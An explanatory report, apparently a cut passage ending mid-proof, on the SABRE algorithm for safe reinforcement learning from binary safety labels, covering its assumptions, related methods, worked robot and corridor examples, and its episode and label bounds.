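# Bennett, Misra and Kallus on safe reinforcement learning from safe/unsafe labels

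## The problem and what must be in place before learning starts

Safe reinforcement learning studies how a machine can learn a task by trial and error without causing harm while it learns. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2023) study the case where the learner's only information about safety is a label of "safe" or "unsafe" for a given action in a given situation. Their algorithm, SABRE (SAfe Binary-feedback REinforcement learning), is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action, during or after training, if the labels are correct, the true safety rule is among the candidates the learner considers, and the designers can supply one safe way of behaving from the start. With high probability, it also finishes with behaviour close to the best that safety allows, but this also requires an existing learning algorithm that can optimise any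 reward it receives and an environment that is not too complex.

### A cleaning robot that learns by doing

The paper's running example is a robot that has to learn to vacuum a house. At each step the robot is in some *state*, meaning what its sensors register at that moment, such as a camera image. It picks an *action* from a fixed, finite list, such as rolling forward, turning or staying put. It then receives a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that might measure how much floor it has just cleaned, and moves to a new state. The new state may be partly random, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This kind of environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

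A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state, and its length in steps is the *horizon*, written $H$. The value $V(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it earns in an episode on average, which can never exceed $H$. Bennett and colleagues measure success by *suboptimality*, the gap between a policy's value and that of the best policy in some stated set $\Pi$:

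$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi) = \sup_{\pi\in\Pi} V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi).$$

SABRE's guarantee compares its final policy only with other safe policies, because a robot that rolled over electrical cords might well clean faster than one that steered around them.

At the start, the robot doesn't know what earns reward or where its actions lead. It learns by trying actions, and some of them would make it fall down the stairs. *Safe exploration* is the problem of gathering the necessary experience without such accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that the common ways of exploring ignore danger. Some pick actions at random, and others treat an untried action as promising until experience proves otherwise. Exploring this way might lose a few points in a video game, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground.

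An agent that learns only from outcomes has to cause a catastrophe, or something like one, before a penalty can teach it anything. Even then, a large penalty may not stop it from causing more. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested penalties on Atari games in which they had declared certain events catastrophic. In Pong, the penalty was far larger than anything the agent could win in a game, but the agent never stopped entering the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. It kept forgetting how bad the zone was and had to go back in to relearn it.

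Engineers often avoid the problem by writing the prohibitions in by hand, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent that sees a house full of somebody's belongings through a camera can go wrong in many ways, and its designers can't know all of them beforehand.

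### What the authors want from a solution

From the cleaning robot Bennett and colleagues draw five properties that a learning algorithm should have:

1. The agent takes no unsafe action, even during training.
2. The agent learns the safety rule from feedback, since nobody can easily write down in advance which camera images mean danger.
3. It needs as little of that feedback as possible, because a person such as the robot's owner has to provide it.
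4. The feedback is binary, safe or unsafe, which people find more natural to give than a number.
5. Requests for feedback come only between episodes, because the robot may have to act in real time with nobody standing by.

Each of these requirements is easy to satisfy alone. A robot can avoid damage by never moving, and it can learn that stairs are dangerous if it is allowed to fall down them a few times. Satisfying the requirements together is hard because the robot has to obey a safety rule while it is still learning the rule, and it cannot stop to ask when it meets something unfamiliar in the middle of an episode.

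### Why a yes or no teaches less than a number

Most earlier work assumed that safety feedback is a number that is positive when an action is safe, negative when it is unsafe, and close to zero near the boundary. Binary labels don't show how far an action is from the boundary. Suppose the safety of rolling forward depends only on the robot's distance from the top of the stairs, and the owner has called it safe at 50 and 40 centimetres and unsafe at 5. The boundary could be anywhere between 5 and 40 centimetres, so the robot has to treat that whole range as doubtful. Now suppose the owner had instead given scores of 4 at 50 centimetres and 3 at 40, and the robot knew that the score changes with distance along a straight line. The line through those two points reaches zero at 10 centimetres, so the robot could locate the boundary using only readings from the safe side.

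Bennett and colleagues make the same argument with a figure. In it, the learner knows beforehand that the safety rule is a halfspace, meaning that one straight boundary separates the safe from the unsafe. With binary labels, the observations form a safe cluster and an unsafe cluster. Every point in the gap between them stays in doubt, because some halfspaces that fit the labels put it on the safe side and others put it on the unsafe side. This gap, shaded in the figure, is the *region of disagreement*, the states in which the candidate rules that still fit the data disagree about the safety of at least one action. With numeric readings, the region shrinks to a narrow band around zero, even though the readings are noisy and the binary labels are not.

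In the figure, the numeric learner's narrow band is drawn at 95 per cent confidence, while everything outside the binary learner's wide band is known with certainty. The safety guarantees differ in the same way. Methods that rely on noisy readings guarantee safety with high probability, whereas SABRE guarantees it with certainty if its assumptions hold. The drawback of binary labels is that the learner can hardly extrapolate past what it has seen, so it has to find the states that are still in doubt and have them labelled.

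### What the labeller can and cannot do

The labels come from what the paper calls an oracle and this report calls a labeller. The true safety rule is a function $f^\star$, unknown to the agent, that assigns $+1$ to a state and action if taking that action in that state is safe, and $-1$ if it is unsafe. Given a state $s$ and an action $a$, the labeller returns $f^\star(s,a)$ and never makes an error. This is a demanding assumption when the labeller is a homeowner looking through photographs.

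The agent can consult the labeller only between episodes. There is no hard limit on the number of labels it can request, but the algorithm is designed to keep that number small.

The labeller judges only states that the agent has already observed. Bennett and colleagues impose this restriction because a state is often something like an image, and nobody has a list of all the images a robot might encounter. The robot therefore cannot submit made-up images of the landing for labelling, and must first get there safely.

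The labeller can judge every action available in a state the agent has observed, including those the agent did not take, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without taking it. For example, the robot can stop at the top of the stairs and end its run there, and the owner can later look at the image and label "roll forward" unsafe. Work with numeric feedback usually doesn't allow this. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), for instance, the agent gets a safety reading for an action only by taking it.

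### The two conditions on which safety rests

Given such a labeller, SABRE's safety depends on two conditions, which the paper states together as a single assumption.

One assumption is that the true rule lies in the *safety class*, a set $F$ of candidate rules that the designers choose before training. Each candidate classifies every pair of state and action as safe or unsafe. In the paper's experiments, a candidate computes a weighted sum of measured features of the pair and classifies the pair as safe if the sum is not negative. The candidates differ only in their weights. Every label rules out the candidates that contradict it. Labels are always correct, so if the true rule is in the class, they never rule it out. Then, when all the remaining candidates agree that an action is safe, it is safe, and the agent can take it for the first time without risk. If the true rule is not in the class,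 the remaining candidates can agree and all be wrong.

A narrow class of rules lets the robot infer the safety of many states from a few labels, but it is more likely to exclude the true rule. A class containing every conceivable rule would include the true one, but a label on one image would then imply nothing about the next, and the robot could never conclude that an unlabelled situation is safe.

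The other condition is a *known safe policy*, one that the designers know takes a safe action in every state. For the cleaning robot, this policy can be to stay put. Bennett and colleagues also suggest a special action that ends the episode early, or one that hands control to an expert. Before the first label arrives, the candidate rules may disagree about almost everything, and this policy gives the agent something it is allowed to do. The agent can also use it later, whenever an episode leads to an unfamiliar state.

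Requiring a safe action in every state is a strong demand. It means that the agent can never reach a position with no safe way out, so every accident can still be averted at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues call such accidents locally avoidable and confined their own experiments to them. They contrast them with losing a point at Pong, where the player may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier and can do nothing at the end to prevent the loss. A vacuum cleaner fits the condition well, but a car at speed on a motorway fits it much less well because stopping dead is not a safe default.

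SABRE also needs a *black-box learner*, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, to do the optimising. Given a reward function, a set of policies, a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the learner must return a policy whose suboptimality within that set is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and after a bounded number of episodes. It must also never follow a policy outside that set, even while exploring, and this is the requirement that safety depends on.

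### What earlier methods lacked

Bennett and colleagues released a preprint of the paper in October 2022, and their survey describes the field at that time. They found no method that provably provided all five properties, though several came close in some respects.

Methods that learn from numeric readings already kept the agent safe while it learned. Turchetta and colleagues had a simulated rover explore unknown terrain while keeping a safety measurement above a threshold. They modelled the measurement with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a margin of error for places the rover has not visited. The rover moves only to places where even the lowest value within the margin is above the threshold and from which it can get back. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also had the agent pursue reward within the region it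 has certified as safe. Both papers assume that a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and both keep the agent safe with high probability.

Wachi and Sui also explain why some prior knowledge is unavoidable. An agent that knows of nothing safe cannot safely make a first move, and if safety follows no pattern, the agent cannot infer what else is safe from what it has seen. SABRE's two conditions meet these two needs. Its known safe policy is a stronger requirement than the safe starting region of the Gaussian-process methods, because it has to cover every state. In return, SABRE allows random transitions and does not need to plan a way back.

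The most similar method is probably the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021). It also allows for randomness, requires safety at every step, and assumes a known safe action in every state. But it learns from noisy numeric measurements of a cost that must be linear in known features, and it receives these measurements during the episode, one for each action.

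Other methods assume the safety rule is known. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, start from a compact model of whatever matters for safety and keep the agent within its limits throughout training. They consider this reasonable because an expert can often write such a model, for example by marking the stairs on a robot's map. Whether this answers Bennett and colleagues depends on the hazard. Stairs stay in place, but a cord can appear on the carpet from one day to the next, and someone has to teach the robot to recognize it.

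AlwaysSafe is part of a large literature on *constrained* Markov decision processes, which assign costs to actions and limit the total cost. The usual version limits the expected total over an episode. As Amani and colleagues note, this is a looser requirement than safety at each step. For example, if a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a robot may fall in one episode out of a hundred. The best policy will often reach the limit. In a small example from Simão and colleagues, the agent reaches, with probability $p$, a state where one action brings both reward and cost, and the optimal policy takes that action exactly as often as the limit allows.

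Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) see the looser definition as an advantage. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they say that in many applications it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over single actions. That seems right for wear on a motor, which builds up gradually, but not for a staircase, where one action can cause a fall. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can also express the stricter demand. For example, each unsafe action could have a cost of 1, with the total capped at zero. They object to the general-purpose algorithms for constrained problems, which are designed to stay safe during training but have no formal guarantee of doing so, and whose published results include some violations.

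The remaining option is human supervision. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame for the first four and a half hours of training and block catastrophic actions before they happened. They used each decision to block or not as a binary label to train a "Blocker", a neural network that then took over from the human. The agent caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, it still died, though the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. The scheme also requires an environment slow enough for a person to step in, and the researchers estimated that it would take years of human time for other Atari games. This is partly because the overseer has to watch everything the agent does, including long stretches that teach the Blocker nothing new. Bennett and colleagues found no method that set out to guarantee safety throughout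 training and also chose which situations to have labelled.

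## How the SABRE algorithm runs, step by step

SABRE decides what to have labelled by keeping track of the candidate safety rules that still fit the labels it has. Write $D$ for the labels collected so far. Each one is a triple $(s,a,c)$: a state, an action, and the labeller's verdict $c$, which is $+1$ for safe and $-1$ for unsafe. The candidates that agree with every label form the *version space*:

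$$\mathcal{V}(D)=\{f\in F : f(s,a)=c \ \text{ for every } (s,a,c)\in D\}.$$

A state belongs to the region of disagreement for an action $a$ if two of the remaining candidates classify that action differently there:

$$\mathrm{RD}^a(D)=\{s : f(s,a)\neq f'(s,a)\ \text{ for some } f,f'\in\mathcal{V}(D)\}.$$

A state is *in doubt* if it lies in this region for at least one action. Such a state isn't dangerous to be in, because the known safe policy has a safe action for it.

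For each candidate $f$, let $\Pi_{\text{safe}}(f)$ be the set of policies that would be safe if $f$ were the true rule, with the known safe policy always included. The *permitted policies* are the ones that belong to this set for every remaining candidate:

$$\Pi(D)=\bigcap_{f\in\mathcal{V}(D)}\Pi_{\text{safe}}(f).$$

A new label can only remove candidates, so the version space shrinks and the set of permitted policies grows.

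A permitted policy is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. Correct labels never remove the true rule $f^\star$ from the version space, so $f^\star$ is among the candidates under which the policy is safe. Even in a random environment, the policy takes a safe action in every state it reaches. The black-box learner may by chance return a policy with low reward, but that policy is still permitted and therefore safe.

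Bennett and colleagues took much of this from active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples to have labelled. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994), Cohn, Atlas and Ladner described a method now called CAL, after their initials. The learner draws unlabelled examples, which are easy to get, and requests a label only when the rules that fit its data would label the example differently. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) states the principle as "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained". SABRE follows the same principle, but CAL can wait for examples to arrive from a fixed source. A robot observes only the states it visits, so SABRE has to plan how to reach the states worth labelling.

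### What doubt can cost

An agent that avoids every doubtful action may miss out on reward. Bennett and colleagues' Lemma 1 limits how much. Let $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of policies that really are safe, and let $U(D)$ be the largest chance that any of them meets a state in doubt during an episode:

$$U(D)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}} P_\pi(\text{some state in the episode is in doubt}).$$

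Then every permitted policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi_{\text{safe}})\le \text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi(D)) + H\,U(D).$$

The loss relative to the best safe policy is at most the loss relative to the best permitted policy, plus the horizon times the probability of encountering an action whose safety is still uncertain.

The proof compares the best safe policy, $\pi^\star$, with a policy $\tilde\pi$ that follows the known safe policy in every state that is in doubt and $\pi^\star$ everywhere else. The two behave identically until an episode reaches its first doubtful state, which happens with probability at most $U(D)$. If it does, their total rewards can differ by at most $H$, so $V(\pi^\star)-V(\tilde\pi)\le H\,U(D)$. Since $\tilde\pi$ is a permitted policy, its value is at most that of the best permitted policy, so $V(\tilde\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi(D))$.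 Adding the two inequalities gives the lemma.

For example, with a horizon of 5 and $U(D)=0.02$, doubt reduces the total reward by at most $5\times0.02=0.1$, out of a possible 5. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an episode loses all its reward as soon as it reaches a doubtful state.

The set $\Pi_{\text{safe}}(f)$ includes the known safe policy even if $f$ classifies some of its actions as unsafe, but it doesn't include a policy that uses just a few of those actions, as the cautious copy does. One step of the proof therefore needs a convention that drops from the class, at the outset, every candidate that classifies any of the known safe policy's actions as unsafe. The true rule is never one of these, so dropping them does no harm. The code for the paper's experiments instead counts the known safe action as safe without checking it.

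### A simple approach and what it lacks

Lemma 1 suggests a simple way to learn. The black-box learner pursues the real reward, the agent switches to the known safe policy whenever it reaches a state in doubt, and these states are labelled after the episode. The agent never takes an unsafe action, and its final policy is within $\epsilon+H\,U(D)$ of the best safe policy, where $\epsilon$ is the learner's tolerance.

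Bennett and colleagues could not guarantee a limit on how long $U(D)$ takes to shrink with this approach, because nothing steers the agent towards doubtful states. A robot that earns a steady reward in the living room, for example, may have little reason to approach the landing. They also could not guarantee a limit on the number of labels. Existing results for active learning assume that examples keep coming from the same distribution, but the mix of states a learner sees changes as it changes its policy.

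The approach lacks a proof, but it was a strong competitor in Bennett and colleagues' tests. They leave open whether it has guarantees of its own or whether it fails in some environments.

### The two loops

SABRE separates learning about safety from earning reward. It spends all but its last step reducing doubt, in an outer loop of $N$ *epochs* that each contain $B$ rounds of exploration. It can start with no labels at all or with a set that the owner supplies in advance. The algorithm runs as follows:

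1. At the start of an epoch, work out the permitted policies from the labels so far. Keep this set, $\Pi_n$, fixed until the epoch ends.
2. Define an exploration reward that is 1 in every state currently in doubt and 0 everywhere else.
3. Have the black-box learner find a policy in $\Pi_n$ that earns as much of this reward as possible, within a set tolerance.
4. Run that policy for $m$ episodes and record the states it visits.
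5. Have the labeller judge every action still in doubt in those states, and add the answers to the data.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the epoch has had $B$ rounds, then return to step 1 for the next epoch.
7. After the last epoch, work out the permitted policies once more and have the black-box learner optimise the real reward within them. Return the result.

The exploration reward addresses the first gap in the simple approach. A policy's expected total reward is the average number of doubtful states it visits in an episode, so the learner looks for states the agent is unsure about. The agent needs no labels to compute the reward, because it only checks whether the remaining candidates disagree.

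Step 4 addresses the second gap. The algorithm sends the labeller only states from the $m$ episodes in which the policy stays the same, and none from the many episodes the learner runs in step 3 while searching for a good exploration policy. The states it sends therefore come from a fixed distribution, so the analysis of CAL applies to them.

An epoch needs several rounds because one policy can't explore everywhere. For example, if a hallway forks, the first exploration policy may lead down the left branch. Once the labels have resolved the uncertainty about safety there, the left branch earns no more exploration reward, and the next policy leads down the right one.

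### A corridor with an unknown edge

A small example shows why the algorithm also has an outer loop. A robot starts at position 0 of a corridor with positions 0 to 4, and an episode lasts five steps. "Stay" is known to be safe. "Forward" moves the robot one position along and is safe only before the edge where the stairs begin. The candidate rules put the edge at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The robot doesn't know that the edge is at 3, which makes "forward" safe at positions 0, 1 and 2 and unsafe from 3 onwards.

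In the first epoch, the candidates differ on whether "forward" is safe at position 0, so the robot may only stay there. It stays, and the labeller judges "forward" at position 0 to be safe, which rules out an edge at 0. The robot still can't advance, because the permitted policies stay fixed until the epoch ends. In the second epoch, it may move to position 1, where it earns exploration reward by standing still. The labeller then judges "forward" there.

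| Epoch | Furthest position the robot may reach | New label for "forward" | Edges still possible | $U(D)$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | safe at 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | safe at 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | safe at 2 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | unsafe at 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | none needed | 3 | 0 |

Four labels find the edge, and the robot never falls, since the fourth label judges a move it didn't make.

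The last column stays at 1 until the fourth label because $U(D)$ covers every truly safe policy, including those the robot isn't yet permitted to follow, and one of these always leads straight to the next unexplored position. The number of steps free of doubt still grows with each epoch. After one epoch, no safe policy can meet a doubtful state on its first step. After two epochs, the same is true of the first two steps, and so on.

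Bennett and colleagues prove the general result by the same reasoning, allowing for a small chance of error in each epoch. If safe policies almost never face doubt about what is safe in their first $n-1$ steps, then a permitted policy can almost always copy those steps, so epoch $n$ can explore wherever a safe policy could be at step $n$. An episode has $H$ steps, so $H$ epochs are enough. They suspect that a better analysis might allow a single loop that updates the permitted policies after every round. This would work just as well in the corridor.

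The corridor also shows how many more labels a learner may need when it can only label positions it has visited. Cohn and colleagues use a similar problem, finding a boundary on a line, to show the benefit of active learning. A learner that can have any point labelled starts in the middle and halves the remaining range with each label. For a corridor of 1,000 positions, that takes at most ten labels. A robot that can get labels only for positions it has visited could need 999, because it has to find out whether each position is safe before it can reach the next.

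### Keeping a learner within the permitted policies

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms don't keep to the permitted policies. Bennett and colleagues' general solution is to put a layer of software between the learner and the environment. If the learner picks an action that isn't known to be safe in the current state, the layer carries out the known safe policy's action instead. The learner can then run unmodified, as if in an environment where rolling towards the stairs has the same effect as staying put. The learner's performance guarantee still applies if it covers this altered environment, as it does in all the cases the paper analyses.

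This technique is common in work where engineers can already verify that an action is safe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues call it action replacement in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to reduce the reward a learner eventually achieves, as long as the layer intervenes only when an action is truly unsafe. SABRE's layer is stricter because it also blocks safe actions that are not yet known to be safe. The term $H\,U(D)$ in Lemma 1 limits the reward lost to these extra interventions.

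Replacement can make learning slow, since the learner may spend effort comparing several actions that all turn into the same one. In their experiments, Bennett and colleagues used *masking* instead, which removes the doubtful actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$\pi_D(a\mid s)=\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a\text{ is known to be safe in }s\}\;\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\mathbf{1}\{a'\text{ is known to be safe in }s\}\;\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

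Suppose a policy rolls forward with probability 0.5, turns with probability 0.3 and stays with probability 0.2, and only the safety of rolling forward is in doubt. Masking gives 0.6 for turning and 0.4 for staying. Replacement would leave turning at 0.3 and raise staying to 0.7, so the robot would stand still more often.

Replacing unsafe actions sometimes works better than masking them. Krasowski and colleagues compared both methods, along with one that picks the nearest safe action, on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Both tasks are control problems with a verified model of what is safe, so the result may not carry over to a robot that is still learning the safety rule.

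### Checking whether an action is in doubt

Both techniques require the agent to know, for any state and action, whether the remaining candidates agree. A class may contain infinitely many candidates, so the agent can't check them one by one. Lecture notes by Ying (2017), *Active Learning Analysis in Realizable Case*, give an equivalent test for CAL, which is to look for two rules that fit all the labels, one that classifies the new example as positive and one that classifies it as negative. If both exist, the example is in doubt.

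For some classes, this test is an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Take the weighted sums from the paper's experiments, and write each candidate's score as $w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the $d$ features and $w$ the weights, each between $-1$ and $1$. The agent finds the largest and the smallest score that the action can receive from any weights that fit the labels:

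$$\max_w \text{ and } \min_w\ \ w^\top\phi(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i\,w^\top\phi(s_i,a_i)\ge 0\ \text{ for every label } i,\qquad -1\le w_j\le 1.$$

The action is known to be safe if both values are non-negative, and known to be unsafe if both are negative. Otherwise, it is in doubt. Each value comes from a linear program with $d$ variables and, for $n$ labels, $n+2d$ constraints.

In the earlier example of the robot near the stairs, suppose the score for rolling forward is $w_1x+w_2$, where $x$ is the distance from the top step in metres. The owner has labelled the action safe at 0.4 metres and unsafe at 0.05. At 0.2 metres the score can range from $-0.2$ to $0.15$, so the action could be safe or unsafe. At 0.5 metres it can range from 0 to 0.45, so the action is known to be safe even though nobody has labelled it there.

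At 0.02 metres the score ranges from $-0.38$ to 0, which shows a small flaw in the test. Setting every weight to zero satisfies all the constraints, so the maximum is never negative and the test never classifies an action as unsafe. An implementation should classify an action as unsafe when its maximum is zero and its minimum is negative. Otherwise the agent will keep requesting labels for actions that could already be identified as dangerous. The flaw can waste labels but can't cause an accident, because the agent takes an action only when the minimum is non-negative.

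The order of labelling also matters. Suppose the robot returns with images from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, and all three are in doubt. If 0.2 is labelled first, two labels are enough, because "safe" at 0.2 also settles 0.3 and "unsafe" also settles 0.1. Algorithm 1 as written would request all three labels, since it computes the region of disagreement only once per batch. The authors' code saves labels by updating the region after each answer.

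A weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple to describe what is dangerous in a camera image. Kernel classes, which score a situation by its similarity to other situations, can represent far more complicated rules. The most flexible ones, such as those built on the Gaussian kernel, can fit any set of labels, so every unlabelled action would remain in doubt. Bennett and colleagues therefore require a minimum margin. The true rule must score every safe action at least 1 and every unsafe one at most $-1$, while its score function stays below a fixed limit on size and complexity. The two checks then become quadratically constrained programs, which take longer to solve than linear ones. The margin also becomes part of the safety assumption, because a limit that is too tight would exclude the true rule.

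Neural networks have no exact test as simple as this. Bennett and colleagues suggest training an ensemble of networks and treating an action as doubtful when their predictions differ, or using a method that gives a confidence interval for each prediction. They warn that SABRE's safety guarantee may not hold with either method. The networks in an ensemble are only a sample of the rules that fit the data, and they may all make the same mistake.

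Cohn and colleagues had already found that a single network's outputs can be a poor measure of its uncertainty. They treated inputs with outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain, but these covered only a small part of the true region of uncertainty. In one case, the positive examples formed two separate areas, and the initial random sample missed one of them. After ten rounds of requesting labels in the region marked uncertain, the network still hadn't found the missing area. In their setting this made the classifier less accurate, but an agent running SABRE with the same blind spot could take an unsafe action that it had classified as safe.

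## How many episodes and labels the guarantee needs

SABRE is safe however long it runs, but its reward depends on how much it has learned. If it stops too early, the safety of most of the house may still be uncertain, and the final policy may do little more than stay put. Theorem 2, the paper's main result, gives a number of episodes sufficient to avoid this and an upper limit on the number of labels. It requires three further assumptions about the learner, the environment and the safety class.

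### A learner with a proven limit for any reward

The black-box learner optimises a new exploration reward in every round, so the proven limit on its number of episodes, $n_{\text{Alg}}(\epsilon,\delta)$, must hold for any reward. The limit may grow polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

Azar, Osband and Munos proved a result of this kind for the UCB-VI algorithm in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). UCB-VI estimates from experience where each action leads, then adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. In the simpler of its two versions, the bonus after $n$ tries is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Under SABRE, the bonus can lead the robot to try only permitted actions.

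UCB-VI's guarantee limits *regret*, the total reward lost while learning. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the main part of the regret over $K$ episodes grows as $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$. Bennett and colleagues divide this by $K$ to get the average loss per episode and find that it falls below $\epsilon$ after about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

### How many policies it takes to cover the environment

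An environment with many separate corners takes longer to explore than one with few. The *policy-cover dimension* $d_\Pi$ measures this. It is the smallest number such that, from any set of safe policies, one can pick $d_\Pi$ policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{d_\Pi}$ that together visit every region at least as much as any single policy $\pi$ in the set does:

$$\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}P_\pi(s_h\in\tilde S)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{d_\Pi}\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}P_{\pi_i}(s_h\in\tilde S)\qquad\text{for every region }\tilde S.$$

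Here $s_h$ is the state at step $h$, and each average is the expected share of an episode that a policy spends in $\tilde S$. The proof relies on the covering policies coming from the set itself, but the printed assumption omits this requirement.

If the environment has $S$ states, $d_\Pi$ is at most $S$. This bound comes from choosing, for each state, the policy that spends the most time there. Any policy's time in a region is the sum of its times in the region's states, and the policy chosen for each of those states spends at least as long there.

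The dimension can also be huge. Suppose a robot has three safe actions and every sequence of actions leads to a different place. After four moves, it could be in any of $3^4=81$ places. Reaching each place with certainty takes a different policy, so $d_\Pi$ is at least 81 for a horizon of 5. For a horizon of 20, it is more than a billion.

### How much the surviving candidates disagree

The remaining assumption concerns how quickly labels reduce doubt. Even when all the surviving candidates are nearly right, they may be wrong in different places, which leaves many states in doubt. The *disagreement coefficient* measures this effect. For each $r>0$, it uses only the candidates that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction $r$ of the states. The fraction of states on which at least two of these candidates disagree, divided by $r$, gives a ratio, and the coefficient is the largest value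 of this ratio over all $r>0$.

Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, calculates the disagreement coefficient for several simple classes. For a threshold on a line, it is 2. Suppose the robot's distance from the stairs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre, and rolling forward becomes safe at 0.30 metres. The candidates that are wrong on at most 5 per cent of images have thresholds between 0.25 and 0.35 metres. They disagree across that whole range, which contains 10 per cent of the images, twice the 5 per cent error limit.

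For intervals the coefficient can be much larger. Suppose the danger is instead a cord 2 centimetres wide somewhere on that metre of floor. A candidate that puts a very thin cord in the wrong place is wrong on little more than 2 per cent of the images. Such candidates can put the cord anywhere, so at every point on the floor at least one of them is wrong, and the coefficient is $1/0.02=50$. For straight boundaries through the centre of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, with states spread evenly over its surface, Hanneke gives a value between $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt d$ and $\pi\sqrt d$. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper limit on the coefficient for decision trees.

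In Bennett and colleagues' version, two rules disagree about a state if they differ on any action there, and the fractions are probabilities over the states a policy visits at a given step. Bennett and colleagues assume that one number $d_\theta$ bounds the coefficient for every safe policy and every step. This assumption is strict because the coefficient is infinite for a safe policy that never goes near the cord. Such a policy visits only safe floor, which a candidate rule with an extremely thin cord elsewhere fits almost perfectly. Designers could restore a finite bound by excluding cords below some minimum width from the safety class.

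The appendix gives a weaker condition, which lets the coefficient grow as $r$ shrinks, as long as $r$ times the coefficient goes to zero. The thin cords fail this condition too, because their coefficient grows as fast as $1/r$.

The theorem also uses the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of the safety class, written $d_{\text{VC}}$, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For the stairs it is 1, because a threshold can make any single distance safe or unsafe, but no threshold makes 20 centimetres safe and 40 unsafe. For weighted sums of $d$ features it is $d$, and for a finite class it is at most $\log_2$ of the number of candidates.

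### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Under these assumptions, SABRE returns a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy with probability at least $1-\delta$. It runs $H$ epochs, each with a number of rounds $B$ proportional to $d_\Pi$, apart from logarithms. The total number of episodes is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4 d_\Pi d_\theta^2 d_{\text{VC}}\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\;+\;H d_\Pi\, n_{\text{Alg}}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{H^2},\delta\right)\right),$$

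where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The part with $\epsilon$ in the denominator counts the episodes that collect states for labelling. The rest counts the episodes the black-box learner uses to find exploration policies, and it is often larger. The learner has to be very accurate, because each exploration policy must come within $\epsilon/(8H^2)$ of the best possible exploration reward. With $H=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 0.0005.

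With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of labels is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(A\,H^2 d_\Pi d_\theta^2 d_{\text{VC}}\log(1/\epsilon)\log(1/\delta)\right).$$

The factor $A$ appears because the labeller may have to judge every action in a state.

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$ because, in the proof, each group of $k$ labelled states for a given step cuts the chance of meeting another doubtful state at that step to a quarter of its previous value. Ten groups cut it about a millionfold. After that, the robot may need many more episodes to come across a doubtful state, but the owner has nothing to label in episodes without one.

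Tightening $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the collecting episodes by 10, and the learner's episodes by 100 if they grow as $1/\epsilon^2$. The label bound as printed only doubles, but the derivation has two factors of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, one for the number of rounds and one for the groups within each round, so a factor of four is closer to what the proof gives.

The label bound holds only if the agent updates the region of disagreement after each label, as the paper's code does. Algorithm 1 as printed doesn't do this, so if all the starting images are new and in the region of disagreement, the first batch alone could need a label for each of its $m$ episodes, and $m$ grows as $1/\epsilon$.

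### Why the doubt disappears

The proof tracks the share of an episode that a policy $\pi$ spends in doubtful states:

$$G(\pi;D)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}P_\pi(s_h\text{ is in doubt given }D).$$

Its target for this share is $\Delta=\epsilon/(4H^3)$.

**One batch at least halves the doubt for the policy that collected it.** Let $\mu$ be the chance that the policy is in a doubtful state at step $h$. Call a surviving candidate bad if it differs from the true rule at that step with probability above $\mu/(4d_\theta)$. Once the labels have removed every bad candidate, the policy's chance of being in a doubtful state at that step is at most $d_\theta\cdot\mu/(4d_\theta)=\mu/4$, by the definition of $d_\theta$.

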